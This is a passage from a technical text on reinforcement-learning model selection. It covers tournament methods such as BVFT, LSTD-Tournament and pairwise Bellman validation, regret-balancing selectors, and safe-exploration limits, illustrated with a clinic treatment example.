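The squared temporal-difference error picks the narrow function. BVFT first compares the true and narrow functions, which together separate the records into three groups: first visits, good outcomes and bad outcomes. For the true function, the targets at first visits are 1.8 or 0, and their average over 200 patients is 0.9, which is exactly what the function predicts. Its predictions for both outcomes are also correct, so it scores 0. The narrow function's predictions are correct for first visits but off by 0.5 for both outcomes, which make up half of the records, so its score is √(½ × 0.5²) ≈ 0.35.

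The flat function shows why a candidate must keep its worst score. Compared with itself, it produces a single group of 400 records. The average target in that group is

½ × 0.9 × 0.91 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 0 ≈ 0.91,

so it seems to be perfect. Either of the other candidates splits the group and exposes its errors. In general, a comparison between two wrong functions may be misleading, but if the true function is on the list, every wrong one must also be compared with it.

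### What BVFT guarantees

BVFT compares candidates in pairs to keep the number of groups small. If values run from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, two functions define at most 20 × 20 = 400 groups, however many states there are. Ten functions together could define about ten trillion, and few of those groups would contain more than one record.

Let ε_F be the largest error of the best candidate as an estimate of Q\*, and V_max the largest possible value. Xie and Jiang prove that with high probability

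loss of the selected policy ≤ (4 + 8√C) ε_F / (1−γ)² + ε V_max,

given a number of transitions of the order of

C² ln(|F|/δ) / (ε⁴ (1−γ)⁸),

where |F| is the number of candidates. The candidates need not be nested or come from the same algorithm, and their number matters only through a logarithm.

C measures coverage and is the product of two numbers. The first is the inverse of the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy chose any action in any state. If the doctors never gave intensive treatment to patients with poor kidney function, C is infinite. The second number bounds how much more likely a state can be after some action than it is in the log. If a treatment sends half of the patients to a state that makes up 5% of the log, the second number is at least 10. This coverage requirement is stricter than the one in the impossibility results of Foster and colleagues, so the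 guarantee does not contradict those results.

The guarantee is far too weak to give a useful numerical bound. With γ = 0.9, C = 4 and 125 candidates, coming within a tenth of V_max takes about 10¹⁴ transitions, ignoring constant factors. If the best function in the candidate list is off by 1% of V_max, the bound grows by 20 V_max, which is more than any possible loss. Halving ε takes 16 times as much data. This is the usual factor of four multiplied by another four, because the grid has to be twice as fine for both functions.

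### BVFT in practice

The theoretical grid size depends on unknown properties of the problem, so Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the grid size from the data. If the grid is so fine that each record is in its own group, nothing is averaged and BVFT reduces to the squared temporal-difference error. Making the grid coarser removes noise and lowers the score, until rounding errors raise it again. Zhang and Jiang therefore try several grids and use the one with the lowest score.

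They tested this rule on five Atari games and four simple control problems, mostly with 50,000 transitions and 10 or 15 candidates at a time. BVFT almost always selected much better policies than the squared temporal-difference error did. On some problems it needed a twentieth of the data that fitted Q-evaluation used. It did better than the squared error even on two control problems with deterministic transitions, where the squared error has no bias.

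BVFT did worse with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Algorithms for such problems usually train a policy and a value function separately, and the value function can be far from Q\*, so no candidate meets BVFT's main assumption. To address this, Zhang and Jiang re-estimate each policy's value function with several evaluation methods and use a variant of BVFT to choose among the results.

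A simpler rule, which they included for comparison, ranks candidates by their average predicted value. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used a related rule on a bus route in Chengdu, where the agent decides how long to hold buses at stops to keep them from bunching. They chose the settings by the trained value function's predicted value, and report that the resulting policy performed about as well as one tuned with online interaction. But ranking by average predicted value has no general guarantee. In the example with two visits, the true and narrow functions both average 0.95, so they tie, and the rule would rank any function that overestimated the values above both.

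### LSTD-Tournament: multiplying errors instead of squaring them

Liu and colleagues removed the grid altogether. Their LSTD-Tournament selects the best estimate of one given policy's value function, not of Q\*. If a candidate is correct, its temporal-difference errors are pure chance and average zero in every state. They still average zero if the designer multiplies each one by some fixed function of the state and action. The method uses the candidates themselves as these multipliers:

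score of Qᵢ = the largest, over all k, of | average of Q_k(s,a) × (Qᵢ(s,a) − r − γQᵢ(s′,π)) |,

where Qᵢ(s′,π) is the candidate's value at the next state when the agent follows policy π. The method selects the candidate with the lowest score.

In the example, one multiplier for the narrow function's errors is the true value. The errors at first visits average zero. The product is 2 × (−0.5) = −1 at good outcomes and 0 × 0.5 = 0 at bad outcomes. Good outcomes are a quarter of the records, so the average is −0.25. The other multipliers give results smaller in magnitude, so the narrow function scores 0.25. The flat function scores 0.50 and the true one 0.

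LSTD-Tournament is named after least-squares temporal-difference learning, which fits a value function as a weighted sum of features. In each comparison, LSTD-Tournament uses the two candidates as the features. If one of them is the true value function, the correct weights are 1 for that candidate and 0 for the other.

Assuming that the true function is on a list of m candidates, Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated policy value is at most

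(24 V_max³ / σ) √( ln(8m/δ) / n ).

σ measures how well the logged data can distinguish the true function from the candidate hardest to tell apart from it. Halving the error now takes four times as much data instead of 16 times as much. The constants are still large. With V_max = 1, σ = 0.1, 15 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 45 million transitions for an error of 0.1.

The bound's weakness is its dependence on σ. Suppose the list contains the true function and a copy with every value 1% higher. As features, the two are proportional, so σ is zero and the bound is infinite, although choosing the copy would change the estimate by only 1%. Near-copies are common because two training runs with slightly different learning rates often produce almost the same function.

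### Pairwise Bellman validation

In 2026 van der Laan and colleagues introduced pairwise Bellman validation, or PBV, which multiplies the errors by the difference between two candidates. If one of the two is the true function, this difference is exactly the other one's error. The product is then large where the candidate is wrong, which makes the difference a better multiplier than the candidate itself. For each opponent Qⱼ, write h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ. The score of Qᵢ against Qⱼ is

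| average of h(s,a) × (Qᵢ(s,a) − r − γQᵢ(s′,π)) | − ¼ | average of h(s,a) × (h(s,a) − γh(s′,π)) |.

As before, the method selects the candidate whose highest score is lowest. It also scores each candidate against a function that is zero everywhere, but it cannot select that function.

When the narrow function is compared with the true one, h is 0 at first visits, −0.5 at good outcomes and 0.5 at bad ones. These values equal the narrow function's average errors, so the first part is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125. The second part contains the same average, and subtracting a quarter of it (0.031) leaves a score of 0.094. The flat function's highest score is 0.38 and the true function's is 0.

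The penalty matters when no candidate is exactly right. Even the best candidate then has some systematic error, and a very inaccurate opponent produces a large h, which magnifies that error. The first part of the score grows in proportion to h, but the penalty grows with the square of h, so very bad opponents lose their influence. Van der Laan and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which the same tournament without the penalty selects a candidate whose error can be made any multiple of the best candidate's.

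In place of σ, the guarantee uses a constant κ such that, for the difference h between any candidate and the best one,

| average of h(s,a) × (h(s,a) − γh(s′,π)) | ≥ κ × average of h(s,a)².

For the copy that is 1% too high, κ can be as large as 0.71, and it would be the same for a copy that was 0.1% too high, because both sides shrink with the square of the difference. Near-copies therefore do not spoil the bound. With independent records and K candidates, it is

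error of the selected candidate ≤ error of the best candidate + (2/κ) × its Bellman residual + (c/κ) √( ln(12K/δ) / n ),

where c is a constant and all errors are root mean squares over the log. This is an oracle inequality, and it does not require the true function to be on the list.

The condition on κ can fail if the log comes from a policy very different from the target policy. If the log has the long-run distribution of states and actions that the target policy would produce, κ is at least 1−γ. Otherwise, κ is not guaranteed to be above zero, and the designer cannot check whether it is without knowing the transition probabilities.

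A second version, IW-PBV, drops this condition by weighting each record by how often the target policy would visit that state and action, relative to the log. Each weight is a single ratio rather than a product of one ratio per visit, as in importance sampling, so the weights do not grow exponentially with the horizon. With perfect weights, unlimited data and γ = 0.9, the selected candidate's error is at most 13.3 times the best candidate's. The designer must estimate the weights, and van der Laan and colleagues provide another tournament for choosing among the estimates. They also recommend softening the weights, for example by taking the fifth root, which turns a ratio of 32 into 2 before rescaling.

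### Results on Hopper and DeepOPE

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They created 15 versions with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random noise. They treated one version at a time as the real environment and collected a log of 3,200 transitions from it. The candidates were a given policy's value functions in each of the 15 versions. They estimated these functions by simulating 128 trajectories from every state-action pair they needed.

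LSTD-Tournament performed well throughout. Some other methods occasionally beat it but failed badly when the real environment changed. BVFT mostly gave the same results as the squared temporal-difference error, probably because 3,200 records were too few to form useful groups. Liu and colleagues were surprised that LSTD-Tournament also generally beat their own methods for comparing simulators, which have access to more information. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by an intermediate amount, because very similar candidates all give nearly the right answer and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

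Van der Laan and colleagues reused this benchmark and added DeepOPE, which has four simulated robots, each with logs of five quality levels and eleven target policies. For each of the 220 combinations of robot, log quality and policy, they used fitted Q-evaluation to train 60 candidates that differed in network, learning rate and training time. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated policy value when 3,200 transitions were available for selection. Hopper errors are in units of total reward, while DeepOPE errors are fractions of the gap in value between the best and worst policy for that robot.

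| Method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, five simulators | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| IW-PBV, fifth root of weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, rescaled differences | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, as described above | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

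Liu and colleagues used the rescaled variant in their main experiments. It also multiplies errors by differences between candidates, but divides each average by the multiplier's estimated standard deviation. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this can go wrong if a multiplier varies mainly in rare states that the held-out data miss.

On the main Hopper tests, PBV's error was about a quarter of the error from selecting by squared temporal-difference error. Poor coverage roughly tripled PBV's error. On DeepOPE, the tournaments performed almost equally, and their estimates were still off by about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies. Such estimates could rank the policies reliably only if the errors happened to shift them all in the same direction. Some of this error may come from the candidates, since no selection method can do better than the best of the 60 candidates.

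Weighting helped when the log contained enough trajectories from the target policy. In a separate experiment, each trajectory in the log followed one of ten or eleven policies, including the target. IW-PBV, again with the fifth root, had a lower overall error there than PBV and both forms of LSTD-Tournament at every sample size shown.

### Letting the candidates learn inside a model

The tournaments compare finished value functions. A designer whose agent will keep learning after deployment needs to compare settings such as learning rates, whose effect appears only during learning. In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022), Han Wang and colleagues build a calibration model from the log, let an agent with each setting learn inside it, and deploy the setting that performs best. The model need not predict accurately as long as it ranks the settings correctly.

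An evaluation may take thousands of steps, and a neural network that predicts one step at a time can drift into states that never occur. Wang and colleagues therefore used a nearest-neighbour model. It looks up the recorded state-action pairs most similar to the current one and returns what followed one of them, so every state it produces comes from the log. They measured similarity directly or with a learned representation that places states close together if one tends to follow soon after the other.

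*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. Earlier tests had used only simple simulations. The researchers built the models from one week of data, about 350,000 transitions with 142 measurements each. The agent had to predict the discounted sum of future readings from three sensors, which measured pressure, temperature and water cloudiness. The researchers varied the agent's learning rate and compared its results in each model with its results on later recorded data, replayed in order.

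The nearest-neighbour method used five models, each built with a different fifth of the data left out. A learning rate's score was its worst rank across the five models. In simulations of 30,000 steps, these models produced realistic pressure readings but were less accurate for the other two sensors. They broadly recovered the correct ranking of learning rates. Two kinds of neural network tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps and ranked the learning rates poorly.

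This experiment tested prediction but not control, because the agent took no actions. The model never had to predict what would have happened if the operators had acted differently. That is the hardest thing to estimate from logged data, and using nearest neighbours does not remove the difficulty. If no patient with poor kidney function received intensive treatment, the most similar recorded case of that treatment may be a patient with good kidney function, and the model would predict the same recovery for a patient with poor kidney function.

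The plant also changed over time. Coblin and colleagues trained an agent on six months of data, built a model from another six, and used it to choose a learning rate for further training in April, May or July 2023. The best rate depended on how much conditions had changed since the earlier data. Rates suited to change in general did well in the model, but the model did not reproduce the differences between the months. Starting the simulations from states similar to that month's made little difference, even though this used information a designer would not have in advance. A model built from a year of data was not clearly better than one built from a week. The study gives no bound on how often a model's ranking will be right.

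SOReL and TOReL, two methods that Mattie Fellows and colleagues published in 2025, account for uncertainty about the model. SOReL uses Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over possible environments from the log, and uses it to estimate how well a policy will perform once deployed. TOReL extends this approach to choosing settings for other offline algorithms. In their experiments, its choices were competitive with the best methods that tune by live interaction. Both methods depend on the distribution giving enough weight to environments like the real one.

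### Comparing horizons, representations and rewards

Suppose the clinic's designer plans with γ = 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so the planner finds the treatment policy that is best at the evaluation discount factor of 0.9. But its computed value for a stable patient is 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30, while the true value is 60. An update with γ = 0.9 gives 6 + 0.9 × 30 = 33, so the value function has a residual of 3 and could lose a tournament even though its policy is optimal. An internal reward causes the same problem, because the planner's values include bonuses that the clinic does not count.

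The designer therefore has to re-estimate each policy's value function with the evaluation discount factor and the objective reward. One way is to run fitted Q-evaluation with several settings for each policy and use LSTD-Tournament or PBV to choose among the results. The designer then picks the policy with the highest estimated value. With 125 policies and 60 settings for each, this takes 7,500 evaluation runs. BVFT can instead compare the new value functions of different policies directly, but its guarantee is useful only if one of the policies is nearly optimal.

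Representations are easier to compare than discount factors or rewards. A function of merged states is also a function of the original states, so candidates with different representations can enter the same tournament if they share a discount factor and reward. Unlike ComparePair, the tournaments do not need nested abstractions. A designer can use a calibration model to compare all three kinds of choice directly, provided that they score the resulting behaviour with the evaluation discount factor and the objective reward.

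| Method | Horizons | Representations | Rewards | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary regression | after re-evaluation | yes | after re-evaluation | the regression can represent each candidate's update |
| Regression test for nested classes | no | nested only | no | one class is Bellman complete |
| ComparePair | no | nested only | no | the log contains every fine state and action often enough |
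| BVFT | after re-evaluation | yes | after re-evaluation | one candidate is close to Q\*, and coverage is very good |
| LSTD-Tournament | after re-evaluation | yes, for one policy at a time | after re-evaluation | the true function is on the list and has no near-copies |
| PBV | after re-evaluation | yes, for one policy at a time | after re-evaluation | one candidate is nearly right, and κ is above zero or the weights are accurate |
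| Calibration models and TOReL | yes | yes | yes | the learned model ranks the options as the real system would |

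## What does a limited amount of live interaction make possible?

A clinic that can treat some new patients under its candidate settings can use the results, as well as the log, to choose a setting. Suppose several learners, each with its own horizon, state representation or internal reward, share T rounds. In each round, a program called a selector picks one learner, which treats one new patient for a fixed number of visits and then updates its policy. The selector receives the patient's average rating, scaled between 0 and 1.

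Success is usually measured by regret, which is the best policy's average total score over the T rounds minus the average total score of the policies the clinic used. Regret counts every patient, including those treated while the selector was still finding out which learner to use. Because all scores use the objective reward, the selector can directly compare learners with different horizons and rewards, without the re-evaluation that tournaments on logged data need.

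### Why an ordinary bandit algorithm fails

The standard way to divide trials among options is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which tries every option and gradually concentrates on the best. It assumes that each option has a fixed average reward. But when the options are learners, their average rewards change as they learn, and each one learns only when the algorithm picks it. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* that a learner that explores at first and excels later may therefore never get enough trials to become good.

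Suppose one learner at the clinic merges patients with good and poor kidney function. It quickly reaches an average score of 0.5 and never improves. A more detailed learner keeps the groups apart. After the first few rounds, its average score over n rounds is 0.8 − 2/√n, which approaches the best possible average of 0.8. When each learner has treated 20 patients, the merged learner averages 0.5 and the detailed one 0.35. A selector that now strongly favours the merged learner may never give the detailed one the 45 rounds it needs to overtake.

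Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, observed this problem on simulated robots. They gave several selectors five copies of the PPO algorithm with different step sizes, which control how much each update changes the network. UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, was ahead early in training but then levelled off because it kept choosing a step size that had worked well at the start and did not switch to those that worked better later.

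Forcing the selector to keep trying every learner at random helps, but it can raise the regret over T rounds from the order of √T to T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants. Agarwal and colleagues' selector, CORRAL, instead adjusts more strongly to feedback from learners it rarely picks.

### Regret balancing

*Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) introduced a selector designed to keep the regret of all learners about equal. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) added a test that removes bad learners. Each learner i comes with a candidate bound Rᵢ(n) on its regret after it has run for n rounds. A learner is well-specified if its bound holds and misspecified if it does not, for example because its representation leaves out something important.

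Let nᵢ be the number of rounds learner i has had and Uᵢ its total score. In each round, the selector takes these steps:

1. Pick the remaining learner with the smallest Rᵢ(nᵢ).
2. Let it treat a patient, update it and add the score to Uᵢ.
3. For every remaining learner, calculate a floor, Uᵢ/nᵢ − mᵢ, and a ceiling, Uᵢ/nᵢ + mᵢ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ.
4. Drop any learner whose ceiling is below another learner's floor.

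The margin mᵢ = c √( ln(M ln nᵢ / δ) / nᵢ ) allows for random variation, where M is the number of learners, δ the accepted probability of failure and c a constant. No learner can average more than the best policy except by chance, so every floor is a valid lower bound on the best policy's average score. A ceiling is a valid upper bound on that average only if the learner's candidate bound is true, so if a ceiling falls below a floor, that candidate bound must be false.

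In the clinic example, suppose the candidate bounds after n rounds are 2√n for the merged learner and 4√n for the detailed one. The bounds are equal when the merged learner has had four times as many rounds as the detailed one, so the selector splits the patients between them 4 to 1. The table assumes c = 1 and δ = 0.05, and leaves out chance variation in the scores.

| Total rounds | Merged learner's rounds | Detailed learner's rounds | Merged learner's ceiling | Detailed learner's floor |
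|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.717 | 0.372 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.654 | 0.495 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.610 | 0.583 |
| 2,380 | 1,904 | 476 | 0.601 | 0.601 |

At about round 2,380, the floor passes the ceiling and the selector drops the merged learner. That learner loses 0.3 per round, so its candidate bound was already false after 45 rounds, but the selector had to run it for 1,904 rounds to detect this, which added 571 points of regret. By round 10,000, the total regret is about 751, compared with 200 if the clinic had used only the detailed learner and 3,000 if it had used only the merged one.

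### What the method guarantees

Suppose the candidate bounds have the form dᵢC√n, where C is the same for all learners and dᵢ reflects the complexity of learner i. Let d be the value for the best well-specified learner and K the number of misspecified ones. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ,

regret ≤ (M + 2d√K) dC√T + 5dc √( KT ln(M ln T / δ) ) + 2M.

In the clinic's run, C is 2, d is 2 and K is 1, so the guarantee at round 10,000 is about 4,835. That is more than six times the regret in the run, but below the 8,000 points the clinic would lose by scoring zero throughout.

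The proof works because a misspecified learner can pass the test for a long time only if it earns almost as much as the good one, so keeping it loses little reward. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a better bound for the case where every misspecified learner loses at least a fixed amount per round, as the merged learner does. The bound's main term is M × dC√T, and the remaining terms barely grow with T.

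The guarantee requires at least one well-specified learner. A learner whose horizon is too short to find the best policy keeps earning less reward than that policy would, so it will eventually violate any bound of this form. If all the learners have this problem, the selector may still favour the better ones, but the theorem does not limit their loss compared with the best policy.

The factor M also makes the regret bound looser for long lists. With the 125 combinations of settings from the first section and a bound of 2√T for the best candidate, the main term is 250√T. This exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until round 62,500. A designer with fewer rounds than that would do better to shorten the list using the log before any live trials.

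### Costs that no selector can avoid

*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) proved that a selector can have regret of about √T even when one of its learners makes no mistakes. The proof constructs two learners whose average rewards move closer together over time. The gap shrinks too quickly for any amount of data to show reliably which learner is better, but slowly enough for the regret to add up to at least the order of √T/log T. Selection can therefore remove the advantage of a learner whose own regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

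They also proved that a selector's regret can grow at a faster rate than the best learner's if the selector is given neither the rate at which that learner's regret grows nor the best policy's reward in advance. The candidate bounds in regret balancing provide this information.

Agarwal and colleagues constructed an even worse case, in which one learner has constant regret when run alone but every selector's regret is proportional to T. The learners behave differently when a selector chooses the rounds in which they act. Regret balancing excludes such cases by assuming that a well-specified learner's bound holds over the rounds it gets.

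Another lower bound concerns the choice between a small set of policies and a larger one that contains it. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, study problems with one decision per patient. Apart from the number of treatments and constants, an algorithm that searches a single set of N policies has a regret of about √(T ln N). Ideally, a selector would achieve this for whichever set turns out to be the right one. Marinov and Zimmert prove that this is impossible. If a selector guarantees a regret of at most C√T against the small set, then in some problems its regret against the large set is at least of the order of

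max(C, (ln N)/C) × √T.

Suppose the small set contains one standard policy and the large set contains N = 2⁷² policies, so ln N is about 50. An algorithm that searches only the large set has a regret of about 7√T. A selector that guarantees a regret of √T against the standard policy may have a regret of 50√T against the large set. If it instead guarantees 7√T against the large set, it can guarantee only 7√T against the standard policy, which is no better than searching the large set alone.

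In the problems used to prove this result, the standard treatment has a known, fairly good outcome but reveals nothing about the alternatives. The other treatments reveal how well all the remaining policies would have done, but their outcomes are worse on average. Marinov and Zimmert show that finding out whether any policy beats the standard one takes about as many trials as finding out which one does. Their result for random patients covers selectors that pick a policy before seeing the patient. For selectors that can see the patient first, they rule out the ideal guarantee but not every point on the trade-off.

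Selection can add much less regret if the candidates are easy to tell apart. Ghosh and Chowdhury (2022), in *Model Selection in Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximations*, assume that the nested classes are clearly separated and prove that the added regret then grows only logarithmically with T.

### Choosing a representation while acting

*Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard and Ryabko, 2013) considers an agent that acts without restarts. The agent has a finite list of state representations, at least one of which produces a Markov decision process. The others might leave out part of the patient's history that affects what happens next.

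*Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) proposed an algorithm for this setting called OMS. For each representation, OMS calculates the highest average reward compatible with the data and subtracts a penalty for complexity. It then follows the best policy for the representation with the highest result. If the actual reward falls too far short of the calculated reward, it drops that representation. OMS does not test whether a representation is Markov, so it may keep using a wrong one that earns enough reward.

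The paper gives a regret bound of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method that explored all representations equally. The proof of the √T bound may contain an error. When Ronald Ortner, Maillard and others published a different algorithm with √T regret in 2019, they described T^(2/3) as the best previous result.

*Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Lee, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) presents a simpler method for tasks with separate episodes. It ranks the learners by complexity and mostly runs the simplest one it has not rejected. In episode t, it instead runs a randomly chosen, more complex learner with probability t^(−1/3). It does this in about 15% of the first 1,000 episodes but only 1.5% of the first million. The method rejects the simple learner if a more complex one's returns are higher by more than chance and the simple learner's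 regret bound can together explain. It compares actual returns because a learner that merges the wrong states may overestimate its own performance.

Ignoring the number of learners, the method's regret is of order d × T^(2/3), where d again reflects the complexity of the best learner, and regret balancing has a bound of order d²√T. Over a million episodes, regret balancing therefore has the smaller bound only if d is below about 10. Lee and colleagues also prove that their method can reach √T if the simpler learners are clearly worse and it explores less often, with probability t^(−1/2). The bound then includes a term proportional to 1/Δ³ that does not grow with √T, where Δ is the difference in value, so halving the difference makes this term eight times as large.

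### Choosing a reward while acting

A selector can also choose among internal rewards by training a separate policy with each one. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with ORSO, which treats the choice of a shaping reward as online model selection and divides training among the policies according to their performance on the actual task.

The selector must compare the policies by the objective reward. If one candidate were the 15-point recovery bonus that led the clinic's planner to make stable patients ill, a selector that used the internal reward would choose the harmful policy. A selector that used the patients' ratings would eventually reject it, but only after the policy had made some patients ill.

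### Selecting among deep learning agents

Regret bounds for deep networks are unknown or too loose to use, so designers cannot supply good candidate bounds. Afshar and Pacchiano mainly used D³RB, a version of regret balancing published by Dann, Gentile and Pacchiano in 2024. It assumes that each learner's regret after n rounds is at most d̂√n and estimates the coefficient d̂ from the observed rewards. All the coefficients start small, and the selector picks the learner with the smallest d̂√n. If the test shows that a learner's coefficient is too small, the selector doubles it instead of dropping the learner, which then needs only a quarter as many rounds to stay in balance.

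D³RB never drops a learner, so one that starts slowly can still recover, but poor learners keep using part of the budget. Afshar and Pacchiano compared three network designs for DQN, a standard deep learning algorithm, on four Atari games.

| Game | Share of training for the best design | Shares for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 43% | 29% and 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 41% | 40% and 19% |
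| Asterix | 46% | 29% and 25% |
| Pong | 58% | 21% and 21% |

The selector reached about the same performance as the best design trained alone, although 42% to 59% of the training went to the other two designs. Each result is an average over only three random seeds. In the step-size experiments, D³RB and a close variant performed best among six selectors and did far better than regret balancing with theoretical bounds.

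The same method can protect against an unlucky seed if the learners have the same settings but different seeds. If 30% of runs fail, three independent runs will all fail 2.7% of the time, and the selector can shift training towards those that succeed.

### Testing and improving policies from a log

A designer may have several policies trained on logged data but only enough live interaction to test a few. In 2021 Ksenia Konyushova and colleagues at DeepMind proposed active offline policy selection for this case. The method starts with off-policy estimates of every policy's value and uses them to decide which policy to try next. It also assumes that policies choosing similar actions have similar values, so a trial of one policy improves the estimates for others.

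In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) also let the policies keep learning during the trials. They trained 16 policies on each of 16 datasets from simulated walking robots, using four algorithms with four settings each. In each step, their method trains one policy on 10,000 live transitions and measures its performance on another 10,000. A simple statistical model of the policy's past results then forecasts how good it could become with the remaining budget. The method continues with the policy with the most optimistic forecast, and uses the off-policy estimates to decide when to try each policy for the first time.

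The table gives average scores for two budgets. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy, and 100 to the best policy that any division of the budget could have produced.

| Method | 160,000 transitions | 320,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest off-policy estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Spend the whole budget training that policy | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Spend the whole budget testing all 16 policies | 78.5 | 75.1 |
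| Adaptive training and testing | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Methods without further training score lower with the larger budget because the best achievable policy improves. Testing alone came within half a point of the best policy available before live training, so most of its shortfall came from not training further. For a one-legged robot whose log contained only random behaviour, testing alone scored 3.8 with the smaller budget, while the adaptive method scored 62.1.

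More training can also make a policy worse. On one dataset for a two-legged robot, the policy with the highest off-policy estimate fell from a score of 22.7 to 6.1 after training with the smaller budget, although another policy on the list already scored 100. The adaptive method reached 97.5 on the same dataset. It has no theoretical guarantee, and it uses half of its live interaction to measure policies. The smaller budget also allows only eight steps for 16 policies, so a policy with a low off-policy estimate may never be tried.

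### Low regret does not mean safe

Regret adds up losses over all patients, so a selector can have low regret and still seriously harm some of them. With scores between 0 and 1, the worst outcome adds at most 1 to the regret. For T = 10,000 patients, a regret of √T is 100, which could mean that 100 patients had the worst possible outcome. Regret balancing also has to keep using a bad learner until it has enough evidence to drop it. In the clinic's run, the merged learner treated 1,904 patients before it was dropped.

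Giving severe harm a much lower score, such as −100, would widen the range of scores from 1 point to 101. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an average score to within the same number of points could then take about 10,000 times as many patients.

Conservative bandit algorithms, which Yifan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, keep the total expected reward at every point during learning to at least a fixed fraction of what a trusted baseline policy would have earned. Suppose the baseline averages 0.6 per patient and the clinic requires 90% of its total. The algorithm must then treat nine patients with the baseline before it can try an unknown treatment, which might score zero, on a tenth. It needs a good estimate of the baseline's average, but no prior data on the new treatment. However, it protects only the running total, so the tenth patient may still suffer serious harm.

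High-confidence policy improvement tests a policy before anyone uses it. In the 2015 version by Philip Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm uses logged data to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's value, and recommends the policy only if the bound exceeds a chosen standard. Otherwise the clinic keeps its current policy. The log must record how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment and include the choices the new policy would make.

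With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a policy's average score to within 0.05 with one-sided 95% confidence takes about 600 direct trials. An estimate that uses importance weights of up to 4 takes about 9,600 records. These numbers are for a single decision, and the weights can multiply with each additional decision.

A bound on the average score does not limit the chance of rare, severe harm. To show with 95% confidence that such harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, a clinic needs about 3,000 independent cases without it. If these cases came from live trials, 3,000 patients would have to face the risk the clinic is trying to rule out.

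Safe exploration methods can avoid some of these trials by assuming that similar settings have similar effects. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe and tries another only if its model implies, with high probability, that it is safe too. It needs direct measurements of safety and a reliable limit on how quickly safety can change between settings. The method suits small changes in dose better than a switch to a different state representation, which could change many prescriptions at once.

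A safety test of a fixed policy also stops applying when the learner updates that policy. To keep the guarantee, the clinic must test each new version before using it and set its margin of error to account for the number of tests. A selector that updates its learners after every patient would need a new test each time. Updating them in large batches requires fewer tests, but the learners improve more slowly.
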